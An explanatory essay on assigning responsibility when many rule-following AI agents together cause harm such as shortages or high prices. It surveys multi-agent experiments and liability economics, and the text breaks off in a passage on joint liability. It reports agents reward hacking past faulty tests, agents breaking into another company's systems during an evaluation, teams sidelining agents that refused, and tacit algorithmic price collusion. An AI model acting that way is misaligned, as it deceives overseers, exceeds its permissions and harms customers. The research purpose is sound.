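# Who Should Be Responsible When Many Rule-Following AI Agents Together Cause Harm

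## What does it mean for agents that follow the rules to cause harm together?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions, with limited human supervision. Most current agents combine a large language model with software that lets it act. The model plans a step, carries it out with the tools it has, takes in the result and plans again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, defines an agent by this loop. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers and, increasingly, to buy and sell. When agents from many organisations act in the same market, they can produce a shortage or a price rise that none of them caused alone, and then it is unclear who should be responsible for it.

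Suppose ten hospitals each have an AI purchasing agent that orders medicines through the same online platform. Each hospital normally orders 100 boxes of a certain antibiotic a week, and the wholesaler has 1,300 boxes. All ten agents then read a warning that the antibiotic may run short, and each orders 150 boxes. This is within each agent's budget and permissions, and is about what a careful human buyer would order. But the orders total 1,500 boxes, so the first eight hospitals get their full orders, the ninth gets the last 100 boxes, and the tenth gets none. If every hospital had ordered its usual amount, the wholesaler would have had 300 boxes left.

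The agents in this story are compliant, meaning that each one follows every rule and instruction that applies to it individually. The tenth hospital suffers a collective harm, one that results from the combined actions of many agents and that nobody can trace to a breach by any one of them.

The platform quite possibly should have had a rule capping orders during a shortage, but then the argument is about whose job it was to write it. Checking the agents more carefully one at a time would not have helped, because there was nothing wrong with them. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren's policy brief on the European Union's main AI law, quotes an earlier Gradient Institute statement that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) likewise argues that companies that build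 models need more than good behaviour in each model, because safety will also depend on the environment the agents share.

The example goes a little beyond current practice. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found that firms rarely connected agents to one another on purpose, and that agents dealing with outside parties mostly had narrow jobs and strict limits. The closest real case they describe is Walmart, where agents from Pactum negotiate with suppliers within set limits. Humans still negotiate for the suppliers.

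Four kinds of party could plausibly answer for the empty shelves. They are called layers from here on:

- The model developer trains the model on which agents run. (The EU AI Act's term is "provider of a general-purpose AI model".) The ten hospitals' agents might all run on one developer's model or on several.
- The deployer is the person or organisation that puts an agent to work for its own purposes. Here that is each hospital.
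- The platform operator runs the marketplace, network or registry through which agents of different deployers interact, in this case the ordering platform.
- The regulator is a public authority with power over the market or the technology, such as a medicines agency.

Real supply chains are more complicated than this example. A software firm often builds the purchasing agent on top of someone else's model, and Nugteren counts that firm separately because the AI Act does. The wholesaler could also ration its own stock, but here it is counted as one more user of the platform.

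### Two cases that look similar

Sometimes one agent misbehaves. Reid and colleagues describe a procurement agent with authority to spend $20,000. Partway through a negotiation, its owner realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. People may still disagree about who bears the loss, but they can locate the fault. The shortage would be a case of this kind if one hospital's agent had ordered 1,000 boxes despite a limit of 150.

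In other cases one person secretly directs many agents that appear independent, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. If the ten hospital accounts belonged to one trader who wanted to corner the antibiotic, the wholesaler would see the same ten orders of 150 boxes, but there would be a culprit, and the remedy would be to find that person. The worry is realistic. Reid and colleagues cite an investigation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that could establish only about 17,000 humans behind more than 1.5 million agents.

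A platform operator can't distinguish collective harm from fraud without knowing who controls each account. The rest of the argument assumes ten real hospitals, each with its own interests.

### What "owning" the outcome involves

"Who is responsible?" is a vague question even without AI. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, responsibility overlaps with accountability, liability, blameworthiness, the duties of a role, and causation. For collective harm, it helps to ask instead who has a duty to prevent the harm, who has a duty to watch for it, and who has a duty to pay for it if it still happens. Owning an outcome means having at least one of these duties.

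Different parties could be responsible for preventing a shortage, watching for it and paying for the harm. The platform operator could prevent the shortage by holding back orders that together exceed the stock. A medicines agency could watch stock levels at every wholesaler in the country, even if it couldn't stop a given order in time. The money for the tenth hospital could come from another source, such as a fund into which all ten hospitals pay. This arrangement might work well even though no single party would be responsible for the whole outcome.

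In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) favours roughly this kind of division and models it on markets, where different institutions hold different powers. He also offers a good test for any such division, which is whether a person harmed by the outcome can reach someone with the authority to put it right. A badly divided system fails this test because the tenth hospital complains to the platform operator, who blames the other hospitals, who blame the software.

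Nugteren proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party can see. Model developers would document what they know about how their models behave when they interact, and state where they have not tested this. The firms that build and deploy agents would bear the main responsibility for testing them in the setting where they are used, because those firms can see that setting. This is a sensible rule for preventing and monitoring harm, but it does not settle who pays, because the party that sees a loss coming may be unable to cover it.

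### Many hands

The difficulty of finding someone to blame is much older than AI agents and is known as the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to an outcome, accountability becomes difficult because it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible (*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, 2023). The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about the problem in 1980. In *Accountability in a computerized society*, Nissenbaum (1996) applied it to computing and listed it first among four barriers to accountability.

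Thompson (2017) explains in *Designing Responsibility* that blaming people individually either punishes those who could not have prevented the outcome or lets individuals "take responsibility" and suffer nothing for it. Blaming only the organisation is also a mistake, because it makes everyone inside equally guilty or equally excused, whatever they did.

He also rebuts the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have," which fits the hospitals very well. Any one hospital can point out that if its agent had ordered the usual 100 boxes, the total would still have been 1,450 and the wholesaler would still have run out. That is true, but it is equally true of the other nine. If we accept the excuse from one hospital, we have to accept it from all of them, and we would have to conclude that nobody caused the shortage.

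Thompson addresses this problem with a test he takes from the legal theorists Hart and Honoré, which counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of other actions sufficient to bring about the outcome. Here, it takes seven enlarged orders to leave the wholesaler short. If we set aside any three of the ten, each of the remaining seven is necessary. So all ten hospitals count as causes, including the tenth, which helped to cause its own shortage.

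For Thompson, a person who causes harm is to blame only if they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. The hospitals' buyers did not know what nine other agents were about to do, and ignorance is a decent excuse if it isn't deliberate or negligent. But Thompson still holds officials responsible if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, even if they didn't foresee the specific event. By that standard, the hospitals have a good excuse the first time this happens, but it weakens each time it happens again.

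Even then, the total blame is still less than the harm. Ordering fifty spare boxes during a shortage is a small fault, if it is one at all, but a hospital without antibiotics is serious. Thompson observes the same mismatch in oil spills and financial crises, where the damage is larger than the sum of everyone's fair share of blame.

Better records would not close this gap. Reid and colleagues give three reasons why an investigator may fail to attribute an outcome to an agent. The records may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to pick out of complete records, or there may be no decisive step because the harm emerged from many individually reasonable actions, which they call diffuse causation. Better record-keeping can address only the first two. In the hospital case, even a perfect log would show ten reasonable orders. On their account, an investigator can attribute such an outcome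 only to the participating agents as a set.

Thompson proposes assigning responsibility before the next failure, as well as looking back at past ones. He would appoint particular people as overseers to monitor how the organisation works and make or recommend changes. They can hold this duty without having caused any harm, and if they neglect it, we know whom to blame, even when many people contributed to the disaster. He wants the overseers to be both independent and knowledgeable, but admits that these requirements conflict, since the people who know most about an organisation tend to be insiders. The ordering platform has the same problem. Its operator sees every order but runs a business that depends on them, while an outside regulator has no stake in the orders but sees far fewer of them.

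### Could the ten agents answer as one body?

Thompson is writing about people who work within an organisation. When no single official is to blame for an oil spill, the oil company can still pay for the damage. The ten purchasing agents don't all belong to one company. Could the law treat the whole population of agents as if it were a company?

In an interview with Franklin and Rachman (2026) in *Q&A*, the philosopher Christian List gives three necessary conditions for a collective to count as an agent in its own right. It must have some representation of its environment, have goals, and be able to interact with its environment to pursue them. A firm or a state can meet these conditions because of how it is organised, but a crowd flowing through a public space does not, even though it may have properties that no single person in it has.

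List cares about this partly because of what he calls responsibility gaps, where a harm occurs and nobody can trace it to the acts or omissions of particular humans. Corporate liability fills some of these gaps, because a court can make the company pay even if no employee, manager or board member is individually liable. Without something like this, List says, we may have to treat the harm like an avalanche, for which nobody is to blame or liable.

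The ten purchasing agents look much more like the crowd than like the company. They all read the same warning, but that does not give them a collective view of the market, and none of them can see the total order. Each aims to keep its own hospital supplied, and these goals conflict because a box that goes to one hospital cannot go to another. Together they greatly affect the wholesaler, but nothing steers the combined effect towards a goal, and no one in the example wants the wholesaler to be empty.

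Other populations of agents may be less like a crowd. Reid and colleagues cite Riedl's finding that language-model agents prompted to think about what the other agents might do organised themselves into goal-directed units with stable, distinct roles. So the answer for the ten purchasing agents may not hold for every population, and it could change for these ten if their software changed.

Moral agency may matter little in practice. Thompson points out that we can fine an organisation whether or not philosophers agree that it is a moral agent. A claimant needs something to make a claim against. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, call this addressability, meaning that society must be able to identify the entity, communicate with it and make it bear consequences. Their example is maritime law. When a ship's owners are abroad or hidden behind shell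 companies, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay a judgment, without anyone having to believe that the ship is conscious or has goals.

A ship, however, has a hull and cargo that a court can sell. The hospital agents as a group have no name, registered address or common property, so a court that wanted to sanction "the agents" would find ten hospitals with ten separate budgets. People could deliberately create an entity for the court to sanction, for instance by making every deployer on the platform join an association with its own money. Until they do, responsibility has to fall on one or more of the four layers.

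### Three settings

Who should be responsible may depend on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings, based on the minimum common governance that binds any two agents in an interaction.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Suppose a single hospital group owned all ten hospitals. The same warning could still produce orders for 1,500 boxes and leave the tenth hospital with nothing. But the group could limit the combined order and monitor all ten agents from one office, and it would bear the loss itself. It would hold all three duties, leaving little room for dispute about who is responsible. An organisation can be wrong about being in this setting, though. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built to deal with human customers or suppliers is no longer under singular governance as soon as one of those humans starts using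 an agent.

The original example is set under federated governance, in which several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment under a common framework. They may agree on the framework among themselves or accept one from a mediating party such as a marketplace. Each hospital governs only its own agent. It can see everything that agent does and still miss the pattern the agent is part of, which Reid and colleagues call a population-scale monitoring gap. Unlike the individual hospitals, the framework can reach the whole pattern, through the terms that everyone signs and the technical system that carries the orders. Choosing between the layers is hardest in this setting because several of them could each do something useful.

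Open environments have no central authority. The hospitals' agents would be in one if they left the platform and bought antibiotics from any seller on the internet, competing with agents whose owners nobody knows. Shared standards may exist, but adopting them is voluntary. No one has the authority to issue identities to every agent, and no single operator can halt a run of orders that spreads across many sites. Baronchelli expects that the future will more likely fall in between, with a few platforms that govern their own agents tightly and nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. A shortage that spread from one platform to another would then be a federated problem inside each platform and an open one between them.

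The open setting also leaves fewer candidates for responsibility. If the agents share no platform, no platform operator can hold back their orders or even add them up, and anything the operator would have done falls to the other three candidates or to nobody.

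## How does rule-following behaviour add up to harm?

Preventing or watching for a collective harm requires some idea of how it forms. The antibiotic shortage happened because ten agents read the same warning. Researchers have studied at least four other mechanisms in the laboratory, mostly by giving language models a role in a simulated market or network and recording every move. Each mechanism leaves traces in different data, which matters for choosing between the layers because a party can only watch for harm that shows up in data it holds.

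### Many agents react alike to one signal

Agents that run on the same model and read the same message tend to do the same thing. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026), 30 agents came online together to build a game, and 18 of them gave their code branch the same name. Matching names are harmless, but matching choices become harmful when capacity is limited and a choice that suits one agent is bad if every agent makes it.

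The best test so far comes from Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*. They had 50 agents, all running on GPT-5.4 mini, commute every day on one of two identical roads. If n agents take a road, the trip lasts 20 + 80 × n/50 minutes. An even split gives everyone 60 minutes, and a road with all 50 agents on it takes 100. Each agent saw its own last five trips and, in most versions, a daily broadcast. The researchers compared four versions, with ten runs of 60 rounds for each:

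- With no broadcast, nearly all the agents switched roads every morning, so the crowd just moved back and forth. The average trip took 96 minutes.
- With a report of yesterday's travel times, it took 71 minutes.
- With a tip naming the road that had been less crowded, it took 64 minutes, which is close to ideal.
- With the same tip plus one sentence warning that many drivers would probably follow it, the average rose to 95 minutes.

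In the last version, about 96% of the agents used the same road and left the other almost empty. Most of the reasons they gave mentioned other drivers switching. The warning apparently led each agent to expect the others to take the tip, so hardly any did. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. None of the ten populations broke out of this pattern, even when the researchers continued to round 100.

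Twelve groups of 20 people did better, staying near an even split whether or not they received the warning. When five people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. They averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80. The average for a mixed group can therefore hide who is harmed.

Giving agents different information helped, and travel was fastest when only about a quarter of them received the warning and the rest received yesterday's times. Mixing models is less certain to help. Claude Haiku and Gemini agents also shifted away from the recommended road, though they did not lock onto the other one. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) found that model diversity increases overload when resources are scarce and reduces it when they are plentiful. So we can't tell whether a population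 of agents is dangerous just by measuring how similar its models are.

A single agent's log does not show the harm. It contains a sensible argument for staying put, followed by a slow trip, but not the fact that 46 other agents made the same argument that morning. To find the cause, an investigator would need every agent's choice in the same round and the message each agent received.

### One agent's output becomes another's input

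In the following week of the hospital example, each hospital's patients still need 100 boxes, or 1,000 across all the hospitals. But eight hospitals now have 50 spare boxes each, so they order only 50 each, and total orders fall from 1,500 boxes to 600. By then, a wholesaler whose agent took the 1,500 as a sign of rising demand has ordered far too much from the manufacturer.

Supply-chain researchers call this the bullwhip effect. They measure it by dividing the variance of the orders a firm places by the variance of the orders it receives. A ratio above 1 means the firm's orders vary more than its customers' orders do.

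Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, tested agents on the Beer Game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s. Each agent plays the retailer, wholesaler, distributor or factory, and decides every week how much to order from the next one up the chain. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, the agents cannot communicate, and a shipment typically takes two weeks to arrive. An agent that fails to account for goods already on their way will order them twice.

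The researchers ran the 25-week game 30 times for each of several models. When all four agents used a small model, Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders barely differed from one run to the next. The wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. The differences also grew as the weeks passed. Customer demand was the same in every run, so all of this variation came from the agents.

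On average, the agents did very well. The Qwen agents ran the chain at 77% lower cost than teams of students did. A deployer who looked only at averages might not notice that one GPT-5 mini run cost 8,644, compared with the model's average of 3,927. Asking the model 100 times and taking the most common answer did not make the orders steadier. Long and colleagues conclude that the instability comes from a poor ordering policy, which repeated sampling can't fix.

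Two simple measures reduced total costs. A hard budget limit on each agent cut them by 25% with GPT-5 mini and 41% with Llama 4 Maverick, and telling every agent what customers were currently buying cut them by 18% and 25% respectively. A deployer can set a budget limit on its own, but someone who can see the whole chain has to provide the demand figures. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) also found the bullwhip effect in teams of identical agents, and sharing information reduced the swings for all four types of agent it tested. Earlier studies of human players found larger swings, so AI did not introduce this problem.

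Some models in the Beer Game broke its basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases, an ordinary fault that testing a single agent would catch. Amplification is harder to catch. The factory agent's log contains erratic orders coming in and going out, and each of its decisions can look like a fair response to the one before. An investigator couldn't tell from this log that customers were buying steadily, and would need the orders at every level of the chain alongside final demand. Measuring instability between runs takes repeated trials of the same situation, which only a simulation can provide, because a real market can't be rerun.

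### Agents overuse a shared resource

Some resources renew themselves if users take a moderate amount, but collapse if users take too much. A user who takes more gets all the benefit of the extra amount, while everyone shares the damage.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the standard test for language models. In its fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains at the end of each month doubles, up to that limit. Five agents can therefore take 10 tons each every month, but if they take more than 50 tons in total, the stock starts to shrink. The researchers tested 15 models on this and two similar problems, with five runs of each. The best model, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for the full 12 months in 53% of runs, while several smaller models never got past the first month. Conversation between the agents reduced overuse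 by 21%.

Those models are old now. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents in the same fishery could write their own rules, fine each other and expel members. These powers raised the survival rate of complete communities by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but the advantage disappeared when the lake could not feed everyone.

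*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative recent version. Four agents manage electricity for four users who have more power than they need by day and too little at night. The agents can store power privately, give some to a shared reserve, reduce their own demand or draw on the reserve. They are instructed to keep their own supply going, and their instructions do not mention protecting the reserve. They can't talk to each other or see what the others take. In each run, all four agents used the same model, which was GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3.

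The researchers changed only how fast the reserve renewed itself. When the agents' combined demand was no higher than the reserve's maximum renewal rate, all three models preserved the reserve. When demand was 20% above that maximum, the agents' early requests averaged 1.21 times the maximum. Within five to seven rounds, the reserve had fallen below the level at which it renews fastest, and the agents' own supply later got worse.

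Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated that four selfish users would have kept the reserve going if they gave reasonable weight to their own future supply. The agents behaved more like selfish users who were also impatient, so they harmed themselves as well as each other. This differs from a tragedy of the commons, in which each user does what is best for itself and the group suffers. The result suggests that better models or instructions could remove some of the harm, which would not be true if the agents' interests really conflicted.

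Anthropic saw a cruder version of this when it asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. With no way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that checked the queue 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

A single agent's log from the energy experiment would show it asking for enough power to get through the night and, some rounds later, getting less than it needed. Overuse would show up in the total withdrawals, the renewal rate and the level of the reserve over time. The reserve's operator could collect these figures without reading any agent's log.

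### Prices rise without any agreement

Competing sellers can keep prices high without communicating if each expects a price cut to start a price war. Competition law generally requires an agreement before it treats high prices as collusion, so agents that only watch each other's prices may not be breaking any rule.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent was told to maximise long-run profit, and the agents could communicate only through their prices. The researchers tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more, while the other just repeated that the agent should protect profits. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the second, whose wording few deployers would object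 to, led to higher prices and to profits close to what a monopolist would earn.

Fish and colleagues also tested why this happened. They rewound the runs to an early round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The main results also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

Sellers in real markets will often use different models, so Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four firms in one market and varied which models ran them. Lee ran each of 11 combinations 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. A unit costs 1.00 to make, the competitive price is 1.33, and a monopolist would charge 2.05. Firms have a strong incentive to cut prices, because one that drops to 1.50 while the other three stay at 2.05 raises its profit per round from 0.20 to 0.34.

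Lee scores each market as (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit), so 0 means competitive profits and 1 means monopoly profits. Markets run entirely by Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.79, those run by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.72, and those run by DeepSeek 0.24. Markets run by GPT-5 nano averaged −0.15 because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying, which left both sellers and customers worse off.

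Mixing models had no consistent effect. Claude and Gemini together reached 0.92, higher than either alone, while a market with all four models averaged 0.02. Lee used each company's cheapest model with reasoning set as low as possible, so the exact scores may not carry over to stronger models. Gemini opened at the highest price in every run, but in mixed markets it earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which priced slightly below it. This pattern is more likely than the scores to carry over. If it does, a law that punished whoever raised the price first would miss the firms that gained most from the increase.

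When Anthropic gave competing agents a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. This was an ordinary cartel, with an agreement a court could find. Without the channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by using a public list.

Logs reveal more here than in the other mechanisms, but they can mislead. Words such as "collude" or "collusion" appeared in the notes for about a fifth of the Claude and Gemini agents' decisions but only 0.1% of GPT-5 nano's, although the markets GPT-5 nano ran alone had the highest prices. An investigator who searched the logs for incriminating words would miss the markets that were worst for customers. The useful data are every seller's prices over time and enough information about costs and demand to estimate the competitive price.

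### Habits spread from agent to agent

Agents often work from shared code, message boards and records of what other agents have done, so one agent can follow another's example. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, argued that groups of language models can develop their own conventions and biases. Critics replied that this can't be distinguished from data leakage, in which the models repeat what was in their training data. Ashery and colleagues answered them in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), but accepted that more work is needed. The dispute has some bearing on responsibility because a model developer could look for a convention from the training data by testing one model, but would have to test a group to find one that arises from interaction.

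*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) offers much stronger evidence that behaviour spreads. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models, though most agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade any workaround and told the agents to report a task they could not complete. Some agents cheated by writing code designed to pass the faulty test.

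The study measures how one agent's conduct affects the next agent's. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams with a shared record of past work, 4% cheated if the record contained only honest work, and 94% cheated if they had seen a teammate's cheat marked "accepted". Agents that cheat are breaking the rules, so this is not a case of compliant agents causing collective harm, as in the antibiotic shortage.

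Marking the cheat "rejected" did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats also cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one agent was told to cheat. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread considerably. Results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

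Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, and every task involved programming. He did not test whether a permitted habit, such as ordering 50% more during a shortage, would spread the same way. It might spread more easily, because no instruction forbids it.

A group's conduct can also get worse without any copying. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, compared single agents with teams running on the same model. Each of its 12 consulting and software tasks set a business goal against ethical guidelines. The teams did better on the business goals and worse on the guidelines. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams' consulting proposals scored 2.92 points lower for ethics on a seven-point scale. Single agents refused more often, which explains part of the gap, but it was still 2.27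 points without the refusals.

Shen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the division of work, because an agent with a narrow piece of the task can overlook the ethical limits on the whole task. Also, when some agents refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and produced the final proposal without them.

In Vaid's experiments, one agent's log shows the breach and may show which teammate's work the agent had opened beforehand, but it doesn't show how far the habit has spread. If the habit broke no rule, the log would show nothing wrong. An investigator would need a dated record of what every agent in the group saw before it acted. For teams like those Shen and colleagues studied, the record should include the messages between agents, since when they stop writing to a teammate is part of the evidence.

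### What the data would have to show

The researchers could see these patterns because they had the complete record of every run. In a real market, deployers, platform operators and others would each have only part of the record.

| Mechanism | Experiment | Result | Does the harm show in one agent's log? | Data that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alike reactions | Ezaki and colleagues: 50 agents per run, 40 runs | Adding a warning raised the average trip from 64 to 95 minutes | No, only a slow trip | All choices in the same round and the messages behind them |
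| Feedback loop | Long and colleagues: 4 agents per run, 30 runs per model | Orders became less stable up the chain and over time | No, only large swings in orders | Orders at every level, final demand and repeated test runs |
| Overuse | Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues: 4 agents per run, 3 models | Agents drained the reserve once demand exceeded peak renewal | No, only worse supply later | Total withdrawals, renewal rate and stock level |
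| Rising prices | Lee: 4 agents per run, 220 runs | Scores from −0.15 to 0.92, where 1 is monopoly profit | Sometimes a hint, which can mislead | All sellers' prices, with costs and demand |
| Spreading habits | Vaid: 20,111 agents, 17 experiments | 94% cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, against 4% after honest work | A breach shows, but its spread does not | What each agent saw before it acted |

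### What has happened outside the laboratory

The best evidence from real markets is about pricing, although it mostly concerns older software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. Where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. An investigator needs to know when each seller adopted the software, as well as what it charged, to find that pattern. Lee also cites work by Musolff on Amazon sellers, whose automatic price changes looked like collusion without an agreement. Fish and colleagues report that Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools, but this shows only that such tools are in use.

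Feedback between automated traders also occurred in a real market during the 2010 flash crash, long before language models could trade. The evidence described here on crowding, unstable orders and overuse among language-model agents comes from simulations.

Agents have followed one another's example in real incidents, but those agents were not compliant. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity evaluation. They shared methods on a hidden message board, and one cited its peers' behaviour as a reason to continue. Anderson warns that the agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much their peers' example influenced them.

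Laboratory experiments could overstate the danger because their agents usually have near-identical instructions and often run on the same model. Anthropic expects real-world agents to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all run on Claude. It still expects agents facing the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

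## What makes one layer a better owner than another?

A party can hold the data that would reveal a collective harm and still be a poor choice to own the outcome. It may have no way to step in, or it may earn money from the orders that cause the shortage. Four tests help to compare the layers:

- Can it see the pattern? It needs data from enough agents, early enough to act.
- Can it stop the pattern? It needs some power over the agents or the market, at a reasonable cost.
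- Does it gain from stopping the pattern? Prevention has to cost it less than the harm would.
- Can it pay? It needs enough money to cover the loss.

A party that only has to watch for the harm mainly needs to see the pattern. A party that has to prevent the harm must also be able to stop it and have a reason to, while one that only has to pay for the harm needs the money to do so.

### Where the tests come from

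The tests draw on the economics of accident law, which studies how the prospect of paying for an accident changes what people do beforehand. An early idea in the field, from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, is the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. If a driver could prevent a collision with a $50 mirror and a cyclist only with a $500 detour, the driver should buy the mirror.

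Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, apply this idea to AI agents. A business that uses an agent may be unable to spot or fix a defect in it, which favours holding the supplier liable. They add that suppliers may resist this because they can't predict how customers will use their agents. But the argument for holding the supplier liable assumes that the agent is defective, and the hospitals' agents had no defect.

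Calabresi's idea also assumes that one party's precaution is enough by itself to prevent the accident, as the economist Shavell (2005) points out in *Liability for Accidents*. No single hospital can prevent the shortage. Shavell instead compares total costs. If x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h is the harm the accident does, then the best level of care minimizes x + p(x)h. This sum lets us compare precautions that each prevent only part of the harm.

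Seeing harm and being able to stop it are separate tests because AI supply chains often split these abilities between different companies. Reed, Austria and colleagues argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) that regulation assumes the responsible party both knows the risks and can control them, but that no single company in an AI supply chain has complete information or controls the whole chain.

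Whether a party gains from preventing harm depends partly on the law. A platform operator that earns a commission on every box has little reason to hold back orders, but it would have more reason if it had to pay for shortages. Liability adds to that incentive only up to the amount the operator can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an injurer with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. The injurer will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000 and so take too little care.

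*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) uses similar considerations to choose between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers could pay, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run. The lawsuit criterion counts against liability for collective harm, because the victim can't tell whom to sue. But regulators often know too little about the risk. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), using both is generally better than relying on either alone.

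### Why fault is not enough

Under a negligence rule, an injurer pays only if it took less care than the courts require, a standard known as due care. Under strict liability, it pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Shavell notes that negligence is the dominant rule in accident law, and that the law reserves strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives.

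In the antibiotic shortage, no hospital was careless, so under a negligence rule none pays or has a reason to order differently next time. Negligence rules also do little to limit how much of an activity people do. In Shavell's example, a careful driver pays nothing for the extra risk of driving more miles, and the fifty extra boxes are a bit like those miles.

A court could respond by raising the standard. To test this with invented figures, suppose the wholesaler's stock is now unknown and equally likely to be any number between 1,000 and 1,500 boxes. If orders exceed the stock, the shortage does $100,000 of harm, whatever its size. Each hospital can order in stages, taking 100 boxes now and asking for the other 50 once the stock is known. This costs the hospital $4,000 in extra work and waiting.

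Each hospital that orders all 150 boxes at once raises the chance of a shortage by ten percentage points. If all ten do so, a shortage is practically certain and the expected harm is 100. Ordering in stages costs a hospital 4 and cuts the expected harm by 10, so ideally all ten would do it, at a total cost of 40 and with no harm left.

Now suppose a court declares that due care means ordering in stages. If seven hospitals ignore this, the chance of a shortage is 70% and the seven split a loss of 100, so each expects to pay 10. A hospital that ignores the standard also expects to pay 10 if it is the only one, or if all ten do the same. Since complying costs 4, they all comply. Shavell reports that, in general, several injurers acting independently will all take proper care under a negligence rule, provided that the courts set the standard correctly.

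That condition is hard to meet, because the court would have to know how ten orders combine, which precaution would help, and what each hospital did. It would have to learn this after a shortage, in a market it doesn't run. Until somebody sets the new standard, every hospital can go on ordering 150 boxes at once without being at fault.

### Why splitting the loss does not work either

If the hospitals instead share the loss equally, regardless of fault, none of them will order in stages, because each would pay the full cost of 4 and get only a tenth of the benefit, which is 1. Even if the shares are unequal, at most two hospitals can have the 40% share needed for ordering in stages to pay for itself. If those two order in stages, the total cost is 8 for their care plus 80 in expected harm, or 88.

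*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) proves a general version of this result for teams whose members divide what they produce, when each member's effort is hidden and only the total output is visible. Border (2004), in notes also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, explains the reasoning. Suppose one member slacks off a little and output falls by $1. If everyone had been working at the best level, the slacker has saved about $1 worth of effort, so its pay must fall by at least $1 to deter it. Nobody knows who slacked, so everyone's pay must fall by $1. In a team of ten, total pay would have to fall by $10, but there is only $1 less to share.

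Let s_i(x) be member i's pay when the team produces x. To motivate the best effort, each s_i must rise by 1 when x rises by 1. But if the ten members divide exactly what they produce, their increases must add up to 1, so they can't each be 1.

The same reasoning applies to a loss. If the parties' shares add up to no more than the loss, at least one of them will have too little reason to take care. The negligence rule avoids this problem because the court looks at what each hospital did as well as the total. A party that can see individual orders is therefore useful even for deciding who should pay.

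### What courts do when they can't trace the harm

One way courts have dealt with untraceable harm is joint and several liability, which lets a victim claim the whole loss from any one of several responsible parties. In the Californian case *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly shot in the direction of a third man, and his eye was injured. Nobody could tell whose shot had hit him, so the court held each hunter liable for the whole injury unless he could prove that it wasn't his shot.

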